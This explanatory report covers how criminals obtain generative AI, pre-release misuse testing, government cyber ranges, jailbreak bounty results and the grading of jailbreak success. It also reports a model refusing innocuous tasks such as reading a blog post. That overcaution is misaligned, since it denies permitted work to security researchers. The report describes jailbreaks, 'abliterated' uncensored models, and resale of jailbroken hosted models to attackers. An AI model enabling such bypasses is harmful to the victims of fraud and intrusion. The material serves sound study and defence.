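# Reducing AI-Enabled Cybercrime: Misuse Testing, Risk Tiers, Platform Vetting, Takedown and Auditable Duties

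## How AI tools reach cybercriminals and who can interrupt the supply

AI-enabled cybercrime is the use of generative AI to help attack computer systems or commit fraud, extortion or image abuse through them. Generative AI models are software trained on large amounts of existing material to produce new text, images, sound or computer code. Criminals mostly use models that companies and research groups made for general use, rather than building their own. The developers who train these models, the platforms that host and distribute them, and governments may therefore be able to cut off the supply.

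AI-enabled cybercrimes target either computer systems or people. In attacks on systems, offenders break into networks, steal or lock up data, or knock networks offline. AI models can help them find software flaws or write malicious code. Fraud, extortion and image abuse target people through computers. *Regulating AI to Combat Tech-Crimes* (Fiorinelli and Zucca, 2025) describes how a finance worker at a multinational firm transferred 200 million Hong Kong dollars (about US$25.6 million) after a video call in which all the colleagues were deepfakes, AI-made imitations of real people. An extortionist can use the same technique to make a false video of a chief executive and demand money not to publish it. Image abuse here mainly means sexual pictures of real people made without their consent.

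Researchers disagree about how much AI has changed cybercrime. In *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026) searched an archive of more than 100 million posts from underground forums and chat channels and read about 3,200 of the threads on AI, with a further sample running to July 2026. They found AI used mainly in spam websites, social media bots and romance scams, and little sign that it was turning novices into hackers. GI-TOC, a research organisation that studies organised crime, is more concerned. It argues that a break-in used to need several specialists, but AI can now, at least in theory, do much of their work for a person with basic skills. These accounts conflict less than they seem to, because Hughes and colleagues did not study organised groups or states, and AI developers have documented serious intrusions that relied on the developers' own models.

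### From training to victim

The ability to write a message that a particular person will believe, for example, begins in training, when a model learns how people write from an enormous body of text. The model needs no specific training in fraud, because if it can draft a polite payment reminder from a supplier, it can also draft a false one.

The developer then decides how to release the model. A hosted model runs on its provider's servers, and users reach it through a website or an API, which lets other programs send requests and receive answers. The provider can monitor that traffic and change or withdraw the model. With an open-weight model, anyone can download, run and modify the parameters, which are the numbers set in training. The developer cannot see how people use the copies they download.

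Most developers add safeguards, which are measures that stop a model from helping with harmful requests. They can train the model to refuse, or add a classifier, a smaller AI system that reads requests or answers and blocks those it judges harmful. The provider of a hosted model can also monitor accounts and limit who gets access. A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards, and a universal jailbreak unblocks a whole class of harmful behaviour. The provider of a hosted model can fix the weakness that a jailbreak exploits. Hughes and colleagues report that since late 2024, forum users have complained that jailbreaks for the main chatbots usually last a week or a few days. On a downloaded copy, a working jailbreak keeps working, and whoever holds the copy can alter it so that it no longer refuses at all. Sellers and hobbyists call these altered models "abliterated"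 or "uncensored".

Hosting is the next stage. The developer or a cloud company runs the servers for a hosted model. Open-weight models are stored on sites such as Hugging Face, which held about 700,000 models by June 2024.

A model on its own only produces text. To write to two thousand people and handle their replies, a fraudster needs a harness, the software around a model (tools, memory, instructions, checks) that turns it into a working agent. When the model's output includes a command, such as to read a file, the harness carries it out, adds the result to the next request and repeats the cycle. Whoever builds a good harness can sell it, or sell access to the model behind it. This is a form of crime-as-a-service, an older trade in which criminals rent tools and labour to others who lack the skill. At the end of the supply chain, someone uses the tool and a victim opens a malicious attachment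 or pays a fraudulent invoice.

A control point is any stage at which someone can still prevent, limit or reverse the criminal use of an AI tool. Whether it is worth acting there depends partly on uplift, which is what an attacker can do with the model beyond what other available tools already allow. The novices Hughes and colleagues observed got little uplift in coding because ready-made attack scripts already served them better. It also depends on displacement, which is offenders' move to another tool, platform or method after someone closes the first. As jailbreaks of mainstream chatbots became harder to find, forum users turned to discussing open models run offline, which they described as slower and much poorer. Such displacement still hinders offenders, but less so as open-weight models catch up with hosted ones.

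### Three routes to criminals

The most direct way for cybercriminals to get AI tools is to misuse a hosted model. *New x47.c Windows Botnet Weaponizes xAI Grok, AI API Draining* (Arghire, 2026) describes a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, whose software uses Grok, a model hosted by the company xAI, to choose among preset actions that keep the software on the infected machine. The company hosting the model can refuse service to an operation built this way.

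Criminals can also run an open-weight model privately, where no company sees the conversations. One forum user quoted by Hughes and colleagues reported seeing romance scammers give a locally run model an invented profile and a stock of pictures, then leave it to answer messages. The user added that it was easy to unmask with a complicated question.

Uncensored models for this route are plentiful. Lin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, mapped 17,104 models on Hugging Face by their descriptions, ancestry and training data, and classed 11,598 as uncensored; a check of 84 picked at random found no mistakes. A third had spread to five other platforms. However, the count includes models that never had safeguards as well as models that had them removed. The most downloaded, Mistral-7B-v0.1, with over 19 million downloads, never had safeguards. Download counts also don't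 show what people did with the models.

The remaining route is an underground service that resells either kind of model, usually under a menacing name. *В даркнете продают обычные нейросети под видом «хакерского ИИ» за $60–700* (2026), a report in the Russian newspaper Kommersant, describes one such service whose source code leaked. Analysts from the security company Positive Technologies and ITMO University found that it ran an ordinary open Mistral model instructed to act as an AI without limits. The advertised port scanning and virus generation did not exist. Of more than 4,000 registered users, about 200 had paid. Other resellers depend on hosted models. Todd's *Uncensored AI Service Tied to Grok, Despite Its No-Jailbreak Claims* reports that, according to the security firm ThreatDown, Kriminal.ai sells jailbroken access to Grok through a subscription chatbot marketed to cybercriminals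 on the open web. Mascellino's *Russian Hacker Turns Jailbroken Claude Into Pentest Platform* (2026) reports that a Russian-speaking seller known as Trim built a commercial attack tool on jailbroken versions of Anthropic's hosted model Claude, combining a hosted model, a harness and resale in one product.

Crime-branded AI services such as WormGPT get more press than their share of criminal talk justifies. *All the Pieces Matter!* (2026), a study of the dark-web forum Dread, counts 109 mentions of them against 968 of general-purpose models and their makers' product names. Mentions don't measure use, but the ratio of about nine to one agrees with what Hughes and colleagues saw elsewhere. For anyone trying to interrupt the supply, a service's brand matters less than the model it runs on. xAI can stop a service that runs on Grok by closing its accounts, but stopping one that runs on a downloaded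 Mistral model requires taking down the service itself.

### Who can still act at each stage

In *Mapping AI Policy*, Curl and Rozenshtein (2026) consider seven kinds of actor, from chip manufacturers to end users, and ask what the law could usefully require of each. The table below covers only three parties and separates hosted from open-weight models because the answers for the two differ so much. "Hosting platform" covers cloud companies, model and code repositories, and the sites that carry criminals' messages and images.

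| Stage | Model developer | Hosting platform | Government |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Knows the data and early test results; controls what the model learns; can retrain or abandon it | A cloud company knows its customer and how much computing it rents out; can end the contract | Knows what developers disclose; controls chip exports; can tighten rules for later shipments |
| Release | Knows its own test results; chooses hosted or open release; can withdraw a hosted model but cannot recall open weights | Knows what the uploader has declared; decides whether to list a model; can delist it, but earlier downloads survive | Knows what developers report; can set conditions where the law allows; has no means of recalling downloaded copies |
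| Hosting | Hosted: knows accounts, requests and answers; can change safeguards or close accounts. Open-weight: knows and controls almost nothing | Knows the files, their download counts and some of their ancestry; can remove its own copies | Knows little without a complaint or legal demand; can order removal within its jurisdiction |
| Harness or resale | Hosted: sees the tool's requests, often not the customer behind them; can cut the tool off. Open-weight: sees nothing | A code repository can inspect and remove a tool; copies elsewhere remain | Can investigate sellers, seize servers and prosecute |
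| Use | Hosted: sees its part of the work, seldom the target's side; can stop further answers. Open-weight: sees nothing | Sees the resulting messages, accounts or images; can block them before they reach more people | Usually learns of the crime later; can warn the public and pursue the offender |
| Victim | Hosted: may hold logs that help an investigation; cannot undo the loss | Can take down a scam page or image; cannot retrieve saved copies | Knows what victims report; can punish and sometimes recover money; cannot make stolen data secret again |

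After releasing a model, an open-weight developer can no longer interrupt the supply, and much of the responsibility passes to the hosting platform, which has far less information. Lin and colleagues found that model descriptions are often incomplete and that, at the time of their study, Hugging Face intervened only when a user reported a model. Governments can compel people to act, which developers and platforms cannot, but they tend to be the last to hear about a crime.

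### One request, two purposes

A provider that sees every word of a request may still not know whether it is malicious. *Protecting Society from AI Misuse* (Anderljung and Hazell, 2023) gives the example of a user asking a hosted model, "what are the most effective ways to hack this network?" A security tester hired by the network's owner and a criminal would both ask this, and both would want the same list of weak points. The tester has the owner's permission, but the provider can't tell that from the text.

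Dual use, in which one capability serves both legitimate and harmful purposes, comes up in nearly every part of this subject. Curl and Rozenshtein note that the skill that produces a phishing email, which tricks the reader into giving up a password or money, also produces marketing copy. Similarly, a model that answers a question about finding a security hole may be helping an intruder, but if it refuses, a legitimate tester finds the hole later or not at all. With a hosted model only, the provider can look for evidence outside the single request, such as a verified employer or a pattern across weeks of use. A few requests can be judged without context, such as those for sexual images of children, which are harmful regardless of who asks or why.

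### The misuse chain

Anderljung and Hazell's paper, written when GPT-3.5 was still a current model, offers a simple way to sort countermeasures by the stage of misuse they target. It defines misuse as the intentional use of AI for harmful ends, which excludes accidents, and divides it into a "misuse chain" of three stages: an actor acquires AI and other capabilities, the misuse causes harm, and society responds. Against a fraudulent message, for example, a developer might restrict the model, a mail provider might screen out the email, and a court might convict the sender.

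Almost every such measure also hinders legitimate use. To weigh the one against the other, Anderljung and Hazell multiply two ratios:

*value ratio* = (number of misuses ÷ number of uses) × (average harm of a misuse ÷ average benefit of a use)

*targetedness ratio* = (share of misuses caught ÷ share of legitimate uses caught) × (average effect on a misuse caught ÷ average effect on a use caught)

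As a hypothetical example, if one request in a thousand is criminal and does a hundred times as much harm as an ordinary request does good, the value ratio is about 0.1. A filter that blocks 90% of criminal requests and 1% of legitimate ones has a targetedness ratio of 90. The product is 9, so the harm the filter prevents is nine times the benefit it destroys. If the same filter blocks 20% of legitimate requests, the product falls to 0.45 and the filter does more harm than good. Nobody knows these quantities precisely, especially the harm per misuse, so the formula is more useful for showing what an argument assumes than for settling it.

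Measures that limit a capability tend to be blunter than measures that limit harm. A restriction on a model applies before anyone has misused it, so it has to treat security testers and criminals alike, while a mail filter or a detective can examine an actual message, sender and victim. *Preventing Harms From AI Misuse*, Anderljung and Hazell's summary for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), gives the example of a ban on all text about violence, which would also stop a model from analysing novels. It advises developers and policymakers to intervene at later stages where possible. Limits on capability become easier to justify when the harm is severe, when later measures do not suffice, or when the limit can be narrow. Logging suspicious requests is a narrow early measure that does not restrict ordinary users and makes later investigation easier.

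The case for intervening at later stages is weaker for cybercrime than it first appears. Curl and Rozenshtein (2026), who discuss the same trade-off, point out that legal enforcement needs an identifiable defendant within reach of a court. Many online offenders are anonymous or abroad, and fast-moving attacks leave little time to respond. The three-stage scheme also groups very different decisions under "capabilities". A hosted provider that watches an account over time has a good deal of context, though it acts at this first stage. The developer of an open-weight model must decide whether to release it without any such context, and Anderljung and Hazell stress that nobody can undo the release, even if severe harm begins to appear.

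## Testing a model's resistance to misuse before release

Misuse-resistance tests help a developer decide whether to release a model, and with what safeguards. Testers try to use the model for harm under controlled conditions and record how far they get, a practice called red-teaming. Most of the detailed public results concern hacking, where testers can often check automatically whether an attack worked.

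### From threat model to release decision

A test starts with a threat model, an account of who might misuse the model, for what purpose and with what skills. Goldstein and Sastry (2024), in *The PPOu Framework*, suggest listing possible misuses from expert advice, past incidents and existing catalogues of risk. For each misuse, researchers then ask whether the system can do it, how well it does it compared with other methods, and whether people use it that way. Researchers cannot observe actual use until after release, although misuse of earlier models gives some guidance.

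Developers probably won't test for misuse that their threat model omits. Anthropic designed the cyber classifiers for Fable 5, a hosted model it launched in June 2026, to block malware, intrusion and data theft. They don't cover fraud and scams that involve no hacking. Hughes and colleagues found romance scams among the main criminal uses of AI, so a developer can learn little about some of the most common abuse from a strong result on a cyber test.

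Testers next run a capability test, switching the safeguards off to measure what the model can do. In the safeguard test, they switch them back on and measure how hard it is to get harmful help anyway. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), its published account of the model's tests and risks, shows why a developer needs both. It covers one model in two configurations. Fable 5 has the cyber safeguards and is open to everyone, while Mythos 5 lacks them and goes only to vetted partners. In one capability test, Mythos 5 had to turn known crashes in the Firefox browser into working exploits, meaning code that uses a flaw to make software do something it should not. It succeeded in 221 of 250 trials, or 88.4%. When Fable 5's classifiers flag a request, an older model called Opus 4.8 usually answers instead, and Opus 4.8 managed 8.8% on the same test. A developer that tested only Fable 5 would therefore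 have underestimated the underlying model's ability on this test about tenfold.

The capability result shows what a model could help an attacker do if its safeguards failed, and so how strong they need to be. A model that cannot write an exploit needs no safeguard against writing one. The safeguard result shows what an ordinary user with bad intentions could get from the model. This result can mislead if the model is weak, because it is then hard to tell whether the safeguards stopped a task or the model was not capable of it. Anthropic therefore built its safeguard test from tasks that two older models could usually complete, including exploiting a flaw and writing ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays.

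Testers need scoring rules before they start, or two of them will read the same conversation and disagree about whether it is a problem. *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026) describes the rules at Scale, which sells this kind of testing to AI developers, businesses and public bodies. Graders rate the request before they see the answer, because the same request looks more malicious next to a dangerous answer than next to a harmless one. They then rate the uplift, or how much the answer helps the user carry out an attack, by what the user would still have to supply. Working code gives more uplift than an explanation of an attack, because a user with only the explanation still has to write the code as well as find a target.

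The two ratings together determine how serious a finding is. If a model supplies a working vulnerability scanner, for example, Scale rates the failure as medium if the user wanted to inspect their own software and critical if the request identified a target. Graders score the conversation as a whole because three partial answers may add up to a working tool. They also count refusing a legitimate request as a failure, since otherwise a model could get a perfect score by refusing everything.

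The developer then fixes what the testers found. Anthropic trained Fable 5's classifiers on examples of harmful exchanges and kept adding new attacks from its own automated attackers. A retest has to show that the old attacks no longer work and that the fix also helps against attacks the developer has not seen. The second check is needed because a model can learn to refuse the attacks it was trained on without becoming much harder to jailbreak. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports both checks for a model released in September 2026. OpenAI reran jailbreaks from earlier rounds and also attacked Astra with its latest automated attackers. Half the prompts in its fixed jailbreak set came from an attacker that had contributed nothing to Astra's training.

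A release decision usually involves choosing safeguards and who gets access, as well as whether to release the model at all. Anthropic placed Mythos 5 in the lower of its framework's two cyber risk classes, but still kept the unrestricted version from the public because of its test results. OpenAI found that Astra had reached the "Critical" level in its framework. With the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI strengthened its safeguards and released it broadly. The companies made these judgements themselves, but governments have since begun to test models before release too. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), the November announcement of its newest pair, again makes Fable open to all and Mythos available on application.

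### The UK AI Security Institute's cyber tests

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, has tracked models' hacking ability since 2023. Its narrow tasks each test one skill in a self-contained setup, such as reverse engineering (working out how a program functions without its source code) or breaking into a website. The full suite has 96 tasks. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* gives the make-up of a 70-task subset that allows comparison with older models:

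| Level | Who could typically solve it | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Technical non-expert | Someone with a technical background but little security experience | 18 |
| Apprentice | Someone with about 1–3 years in security | 25 |
| Practitioner | Someone with 3–10 years | 19 |
| Expert | Someone with 10 years or more | 8 |

No model could complete an expert-level cyber task before April 2025. A year later, Mythos Preview succeeded on such tasks 73% of the time, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview, a forerunner of Mythos 5, only to selected partners.

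AISI also estimates how long each task would take a human expert, and uses these estimates to track the length of task that the best models complete 80% of the time. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* estimates that this length doubled every 4.7 months from late 2024 to February 2026. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, both from April 2026, beat that trend by a wide margin. The suite is now too easy to measure such models properly. Only six of its tasks would take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt.

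A real intrusion requires many such skills in sequence, so AISI also builds cyber ranges, which are simulated networks with planted weaknesses. One range, The Last Ones, imitates a company network of about 20 machines in four sections. The model starts with no passwords and has to reach a protected database through a 32-step attack, which includes finding weaknesses, stealing login details and moving from machine to machine. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it.

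Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Opus 4.6. The Decoder reported that GPT-5.5 then finished in 2 of 10 attempts. In a later round of AISI tests, GPT-5.5 finished in 3 of 10 attempts and a newer version of Mythos Preview finished in 6 of 10. The newer version also completed Cooling Tower, a simulated industrial control system, in 3 of 10 attempts. No model had solved it before, and the original Mythos Preview had tried and failed. A test result therefore applies only to the exact version tested, even when a newer version has the same name.

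Both models could complete the attack, but ten attempts are too few to tell which was better at it. At 95% confidence, 3 successes in 10 are compatible with a true success rate from about 7% to 65%, and 2 in 10 with a rate from about 3% to 56%.

They also don't show whether a model could attack a well-defended network. The model starts with access to the network, no defenders respond, and it is not penalized for setting off alarms. AISI concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once someone had given it access. A newer range, Doing Life, resembles The Last Ones but adds basic protections such as antivirus software on every machine. By June 2026 no model had completed it, including Mythos 5, which had finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts. This is somewhat encouraging for defenders, but the best attempts at Doing Life reached step 21 of 23.

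Other features of the setup make the scores too low. AISI capped each range attempt at 100 million tokens (the fragments of text that models process), and performance was still improving at the cap. An attempt of that length cost roughly $85 with Opus 4.6 at list prices. A criminal with a larger budget could let the model run longer or try again.

### The attacks on Fable 5's safeguards

AISI's ranges measure capability. Before launching Fable 5, Anthropic also needed to know whether its safeguards would keep that capability out of criminal hands. They work in two stages: a probe reads the model's internal activity in every conversation and passes anything suspicious to a second model, which helps decide whether to block it. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* puts the total testing effort at thousands of hours, shared among the US government,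 AISI, private organisations and its own staff. Testers looked for jailbreaks that worked on one task and, more importantly, for a universal jailbreak. The system card gives these results:

| Tester | Target | Effort | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | Launch version of the safeguards | A few hours, then about two days | Answers to single harmful questions within hours; later, some multi-step attack work, but no reliable completion of long tasks |
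| Public bug bounty (rewards for anyone who finds a jailbreak) | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | About 100,000 attempts over roughly 1,000 hours | Two jailbreaks for single tasks, none universal |
| Private bug bounty | Fable 5 | 2,000 submissions | No successful jailbreak |
| Anthropic's automated attacker | Fable 5 | Up to 400 turns per run | Completed 5% of tasks, against 57% on Opus 4.8 with its usual safeguards |
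| Trajectory Labs | Mostly Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | Five days adapting one attack, about five more seeking a universal one | One Firefox exploit and some simpler tasks; no universal jailbreak |
| 10a Labs | Mostly Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | About 20 hours on ransomware | No success |
| ALICE | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | Not stated | Inconsistent blocking of borderline requests; no task completed |
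| Unnamed partner | Launch version of the safeguards | 30 public jailbreaks on single requests | No harmful answers |

The public bounty has the biggest numbers but is weaker evidence than it looks, for reasons Anthropic acknowledges. Participants attacked a stand-in whose safeguards were similar but not identical to Fable 5's. They also could not automate their attempts through an API or rewind a conversation after a block, and real attackers may be able to do both.

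AISI's result deserves more weight because its experts attacked the launch version and made more progress than the bounty hunters. AISI warned that these were interim findings from a compressed schedule and that the time it took should not be used to measure the safeguards' robustness. Its testing was still under way when Anthropic released the model. Anthropic said it expected the safeguards to withstand several days of continuous attack by top experts. AISI's results covered only about two days, too little to show much about how the safeguards would hold up in the second week.

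Safeguards can also act too late. On ExploitBench, a set of exploit-writing exercises, Fable 5's safeguards flagged 407 of 410 attempts, but only after 27 turns on average. By then, the model may have already helped an attacker. Anthropic does not think any provider can achieve perfect resistance today, and expects someone to find a universal jailbreak eventually. It aims to make one very expensive to develop and relies on monitoring to catch whoever uses it.

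Strict safeguards can hinder legitimate users. SC Media's *‘Mythos-level’ Fable model released to public* quotes Valentina Palmiotti, who leads offensive security research at IBM's X-Force, complaining that Fable 5 rejected even innocuous tasks such as reading a blog post. In Anthropic's own earlier test, the model had refused only 0.01% of harmless requests sent through the API. That test covered 16 policy areas, and perhaps few of its prompts resembled a security researcher's daily work. Anthropic later decided to let Fable 5.1, released in September, look for vulnerabilities in source code.

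OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI tested the model alone, without the classifiers that protect it in normal use, while Anthropic's automated attacker faced the model and its classifiers together. The failure rates, 8.5% for Astra and 5% for Fable 5, therefore cannot show which product is safer. The gap between OpenAI's two models may also overstate the improvement, because OpenAI's attackers wrote the fixed prompts specifically to defeat its earlier models.

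### Six models, one set of prompts

To compare developers, a buyer or regulator needs someone to put the same prompts to every developer's models. Scale did this in September 2026 and published the results in November. It tested six models with 1,849 prompts written by people, covering eight kinds of attacker capability and 20 tactics for getting a model to cooperate. Another language model judged the answers and marked an answer as a violation if it was offensive in purpose and specific enough to act on.

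The worst performer, an open-weight model, produced violations on 44% of the prompts (about 810). Every closed frontier model (a leading model whose developer keeps the weights private) stayed under 16%, and the two best stayed under 1%. Oathout and colleagues conclude that a frontier model protects no one by refusing to explain how a port scanner works, because an attacker can get the answer from a more permissive model.

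The ranking of open and closed models is plausible, but the percentages should be treated with caution. Scale sells such tests, so it benefits from results that make them look necessary. Each prompt was a single question, although Oathout and colleagues themselves recommend testing a model the way attackers use it, as an agent that writes and runs code. The test also measures willingness more than ability. A model that answers 44% of harmful prompts badly may be less useful to a criminal than one that answers 10% of them well. But AISI found the best open-weight models only four to seven months behind closed ones in hacking ability, so the open models' answers are unlikely to be useless.

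### How much a clean result proves

When testers find no jailbreak, either none exists or they have not tried hard enough. Suppose they make *n* attempts, each with the same chance *p* of success, and all of them fail. The probability of that is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest value of *p* that is still compatible with the result at 95% confidence, set this probability to 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

*n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

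For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three. Fable 5's private bounty had 2,000 submissions and no successes, so the true success rate could still be as high as 3/2,000, or 0.15%. The approximation is rough for only ten attempts, but calculated exactly, the success rate of a model that fails a cyber range in all ten could still be as high as about 26%.

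A low success rate protects a model only if attackers give up early. The chance of at least one success in *k* tries is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ. If each try has a 1% chance, then for 100 tries:

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 1 − 0.37 = 0.63

A safeguard that stops 99% of attempts fails at least once against about 63% of attackers who try 100 times. This makes the private bounty's result less reassuring. If the true success rate for attacks were at the upper limit of 0.15%, an attacker who made another 2,000 attempts would have a 95% chance of getting through at least once. OpenAI applies this reasoning in one of its tests of Astra, in which automated attackers adapt to the model's answers. The model passes only if it withstands every attack in a budget of *n*.

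Both calculations assume that attempts are independent and equally likely to succeed. Real attempts break these assumptions in ways that can raise or lower the chance of success. Attackers learn from refusals, so their later attempts are likely to be better than their first, and once one person finds a jailbreak, others can copy it. But a hundred slight variations on one bad idea may all fail for the same reason, so they count for little more than one attempt. The provider of a hosted model can also close an account after a few suspicious requests.

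The 3/*n* limit also applies only to attackers who resemble the testers. A developer learns little about a state hacking unit with months to spend from two thousand submissions by vetted bounty hunters. Goldstein and Sastry point out that people discover what a model can do largely by trial and error, and that a better prompt or an extra tool may bring out an ability that capability tests missed. If finding such abilities depends mostly on the amount of labour, a developer with a small red team may declare a model safe and members of the public may show within days that it isn't.

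### When the test itself is a crime

A hacking test is lawful when the testers own the target or have permission to attack it, and AISI's ranges exist only for such tests. Outsiders who test a company's model without an invitation have less protection, since the company may close their accounts. Goldstein and Sastry cite a proposal for a safe harbour, under which developers would promise not to punish research done in good faith. They also worry that confidentiality agreements may stop invited testers from speaking out when a company misrepresents their findings.

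Testers cannot rely on a developer's permission when checking whether an image model can produce sexual images of children. The direct test is to ask the model for one, but a tester who succeeds has made an illegal image. Kale, Portnoff and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, describe what each group may do, mainly under US law. Developers may not generate such images and, with narrow exceptions, may not possess existing ones. Reporting hotlines may hold known images to help identify victims and get copies removed, but may not test whether a model can make new ones. Police may run such tests, but often lack the money or technical skill.

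Some developers therefore skip this test, and others test a harmless substitute. Kale and colleagues demonstrate such a substitute by training an image model on pictures of blond people and, separately, pictures of people in glasses. The model could then produce blond people in glasses, although its training data included no such pictures. By analogy, a model trained on ordinary pictures of children and on adult pornography might combine the two, even if its developer had removed every abusive image from the training data. The substitute test shows that the danger is real in principle, but not whether a particular model's safeguards would stop a particular request, which is what the developer needs to know before release.

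Kale and colleagues want lawmakers to let vetted institutions run the real test under secure, limited conditions. The UK government proposed such a scheme in November 2025, in an amendment to its Crime and Policing Bill. The amendment would let ministers designate AI developers and child-protection organisations, such as the Internet Watch Foundation, as authorised testers. They could then check, without committing an offence, what a model can generate. The amendment would also cover extreme pornography and intimate images made without consent. It would permit these tests but not require them, so a developer could still choose not to find out what its model can generate.

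## What misuse test scores mean and how bypasses are graded

Misuse test results are usually percentages, such as the share of attacks that got harmful help from a model. The percentage can misstate the danger if the scorer counts harmless answers as harmful or credits the model with work that its harness did. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (Riegler, Schwall and colleagues, 2026) demonstrated both errors. A percentage also doesn't measure how serious any single jailbreak is. Anthropic proposed a severity scale in July 2026, after the US government had suspended two of its models over a jailbreak. At the time of the suspension, there was no agreed way to measure the jailbreak's severity.

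### Refusals counted as successes

In the first experiment, small open-weight models generated attacks on two hosted models, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4. Each target faced 225 attacks, 75 for each of three tasks: giving explosives instructions, writing a phishing email template and breaking into a computer system. GPT-4o and Claude scored each other's answers from 0 to 1 for how fully they complied, and a score of 0.6 or more counted as a successful attack.

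One researcher then read every answer the judge had counted as a success. An answer passed only if it gave concrete steps that someone could carry out. As a further check, three AI graders applied StrongREJECT, a published scoring guide for harmful answers.

| Measure | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Success according to the AI judge | 137 of 225 (60.9%) | 90 of 225 (40.0%) |
| Actionable harm according to the human reader | 103 of 225 (45.8%) | 0 of 225 (0%) |
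| StrongREJECT, the two graders that scored every answer | 42.7% and 44.0% | 11.6% and 4.9% |
| StrongREJECT, a Claude grader that declined to score 51 answers | 13.6% | 1.9% |

The human reader rejected a quarter of the attacks that the judge had counted as successful against GPT-4o, and all of those against Claude. Claude had reinterpreted the request harmlessly, given general information with warnings, or refused in a structured format that the judge scored as compliance. A buyer who rejected any model with a judged jailbreak rate above 30% would have rejected both models and missed this difference. During the run, the judged success rate against Claude rose from 6.7% to 46.7%, but the human reader found none of the answers usable, so the attackers were apparently learning to elicit responses that the judge would count as successes.

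The ranking of the two models is better supported than any of the percentages. Only one person did the reading, once, and kept no record of individual decisions, so nobody can measure how far a second reader would have agreed. Claude's zero also depends on the threshold that person used. StrongREJECT, which gives some credit for partial compliance, scores Claude between 1.9% and 11.6%. The reader skipped answers that the judge had scored low, so any harmful ones among them went uncounted. Newer models had replaced both targets by mid-2026, and Riegler and colleagues expect other models to show a gap between judged and actual harm, but don't expect its size to carry over.

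A similar gap appears in newer models. In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, Franco (2026) had five AI judges recheck every success flagged by a single automated scorer, and required four of them to agree. Depending on the type of attack, the panel confirmed 15.5–55% of the flagged successes against Opus 4.8 and 30–60% against Fable 5. However, some of the rejected answers may have been harmful. Four of the judges rated 58–67% of all the flagged answers harmful, but the fifth, Gemini 3.8 Flash, rated only 20% harmful. Because Gemini rated so few answers harmful, the rule often required all four other judges to agree. A tester could change a model's published score about threefold by choosing a different judge.

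Even an answer that complies may be poor. Riegler and colleagues cite earlier work on a "jailbreak tax", in which jailbroken models lost up to 92% of their accuracy on reasoning tasks. Developers should not count on this loss for protection, because *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), a methodology paper, points to newer research in which it disappears as models become more capable. Poor answers may therefore stop being a reason to doubt high scores, though misread refusals will remain one.

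### Measures closer to harm

Riegler and colleagues call their alternative the Effective Harm Rate, the share of attacks that produce verified, actionable harmful content. Its main weakness, as they acknowledge, is that "actionable" has no agreed definition. *CyberDualEval* (Saebo, Piccoli and colleagues, 2026) defines it more precisely for hacking, using a four-level score for how much work an attacker would still have to do after receiving a correct answer. At level 1, the answer only shows that a flaw exists and that an outsider can trigger it. At level 4, the answer achieves the attacker's goal as is or with trivial changes.

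They also tested whether answers at higher levels help attackers more. Two AI agents tried to build working attacks with and without a demonstration of the flaw to start from. Out of 27 tasks, Level 4 demonstrations raised one agent's successes from 15 to 26 and the other's from 21 to 26. Level 3 demonstrations helped less overall, raising successes from 14 to 17 for one agent and from 11 to 18 for the other, out of 24 tasks. The score does seem to track how much an answer helps, at least for these agents.

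Another option is to measure how much an attacker has to spend. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) estimates the cost of reliably jailbreaking four leading models into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. The estimate was under $300 each for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, while Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the attempts. These estimates are useful for comparing models, but a cheap jailbreak may not give an attacker any capability they didn't already have.

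Attack success rates can also make a system look safer than it is. *Beyond Attack-Success Rate* (2026) proposes grading an AI agent by the worst action it took. On AgentDojo, a set of test tasks for agents, this method showed that a defence with a recorded attack success rate of zero still let through an action outside the agent's permitted scope. Refusal rates remain popular. On 1 December, Artificial Analysis launched a public safety index (*Toward a safer future*, 2026) that measures how well models refuse harmful requests while answering harmless ones. The index is useful to someone choosing a product, but it reveals little about how much damage the answers that get through could do.

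### What the model does and what the harness does

In their second experiment, Riegler and colleagues gave the same small 1.2-billion-parameter model a different job. They wrote a program of about 550 lines with nine planted flaws, each of a different type, and added harmless code that looked suspicious. The model worked inside a harness that searched the code for known risky patterns, ran the program on hand-made inputs and detected the resulting crashes.

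The full system found all nine flaws in about four minutes on an ordinary laptop. The researchers then removed the hand-made inputs, the pattern search and a step that tidied the labels afterwards. Without these parts, the model could not crash the program through any of the flaws. It pointed to the right line of code for two of them and named the type correctly for one.

Crediting the model with nine out of nine would therefore be badly wrong. Conventional software analysis accounted for seven of the flaws, and another component also found the only flaw credited to the model's own reading of the code. The comparison shows only that the harness was necessary, because nothing else changed. Showing that the model was unnecessary would require running the harness without it, though the breakdown by flaw suggests that the harness would do nearly as well.

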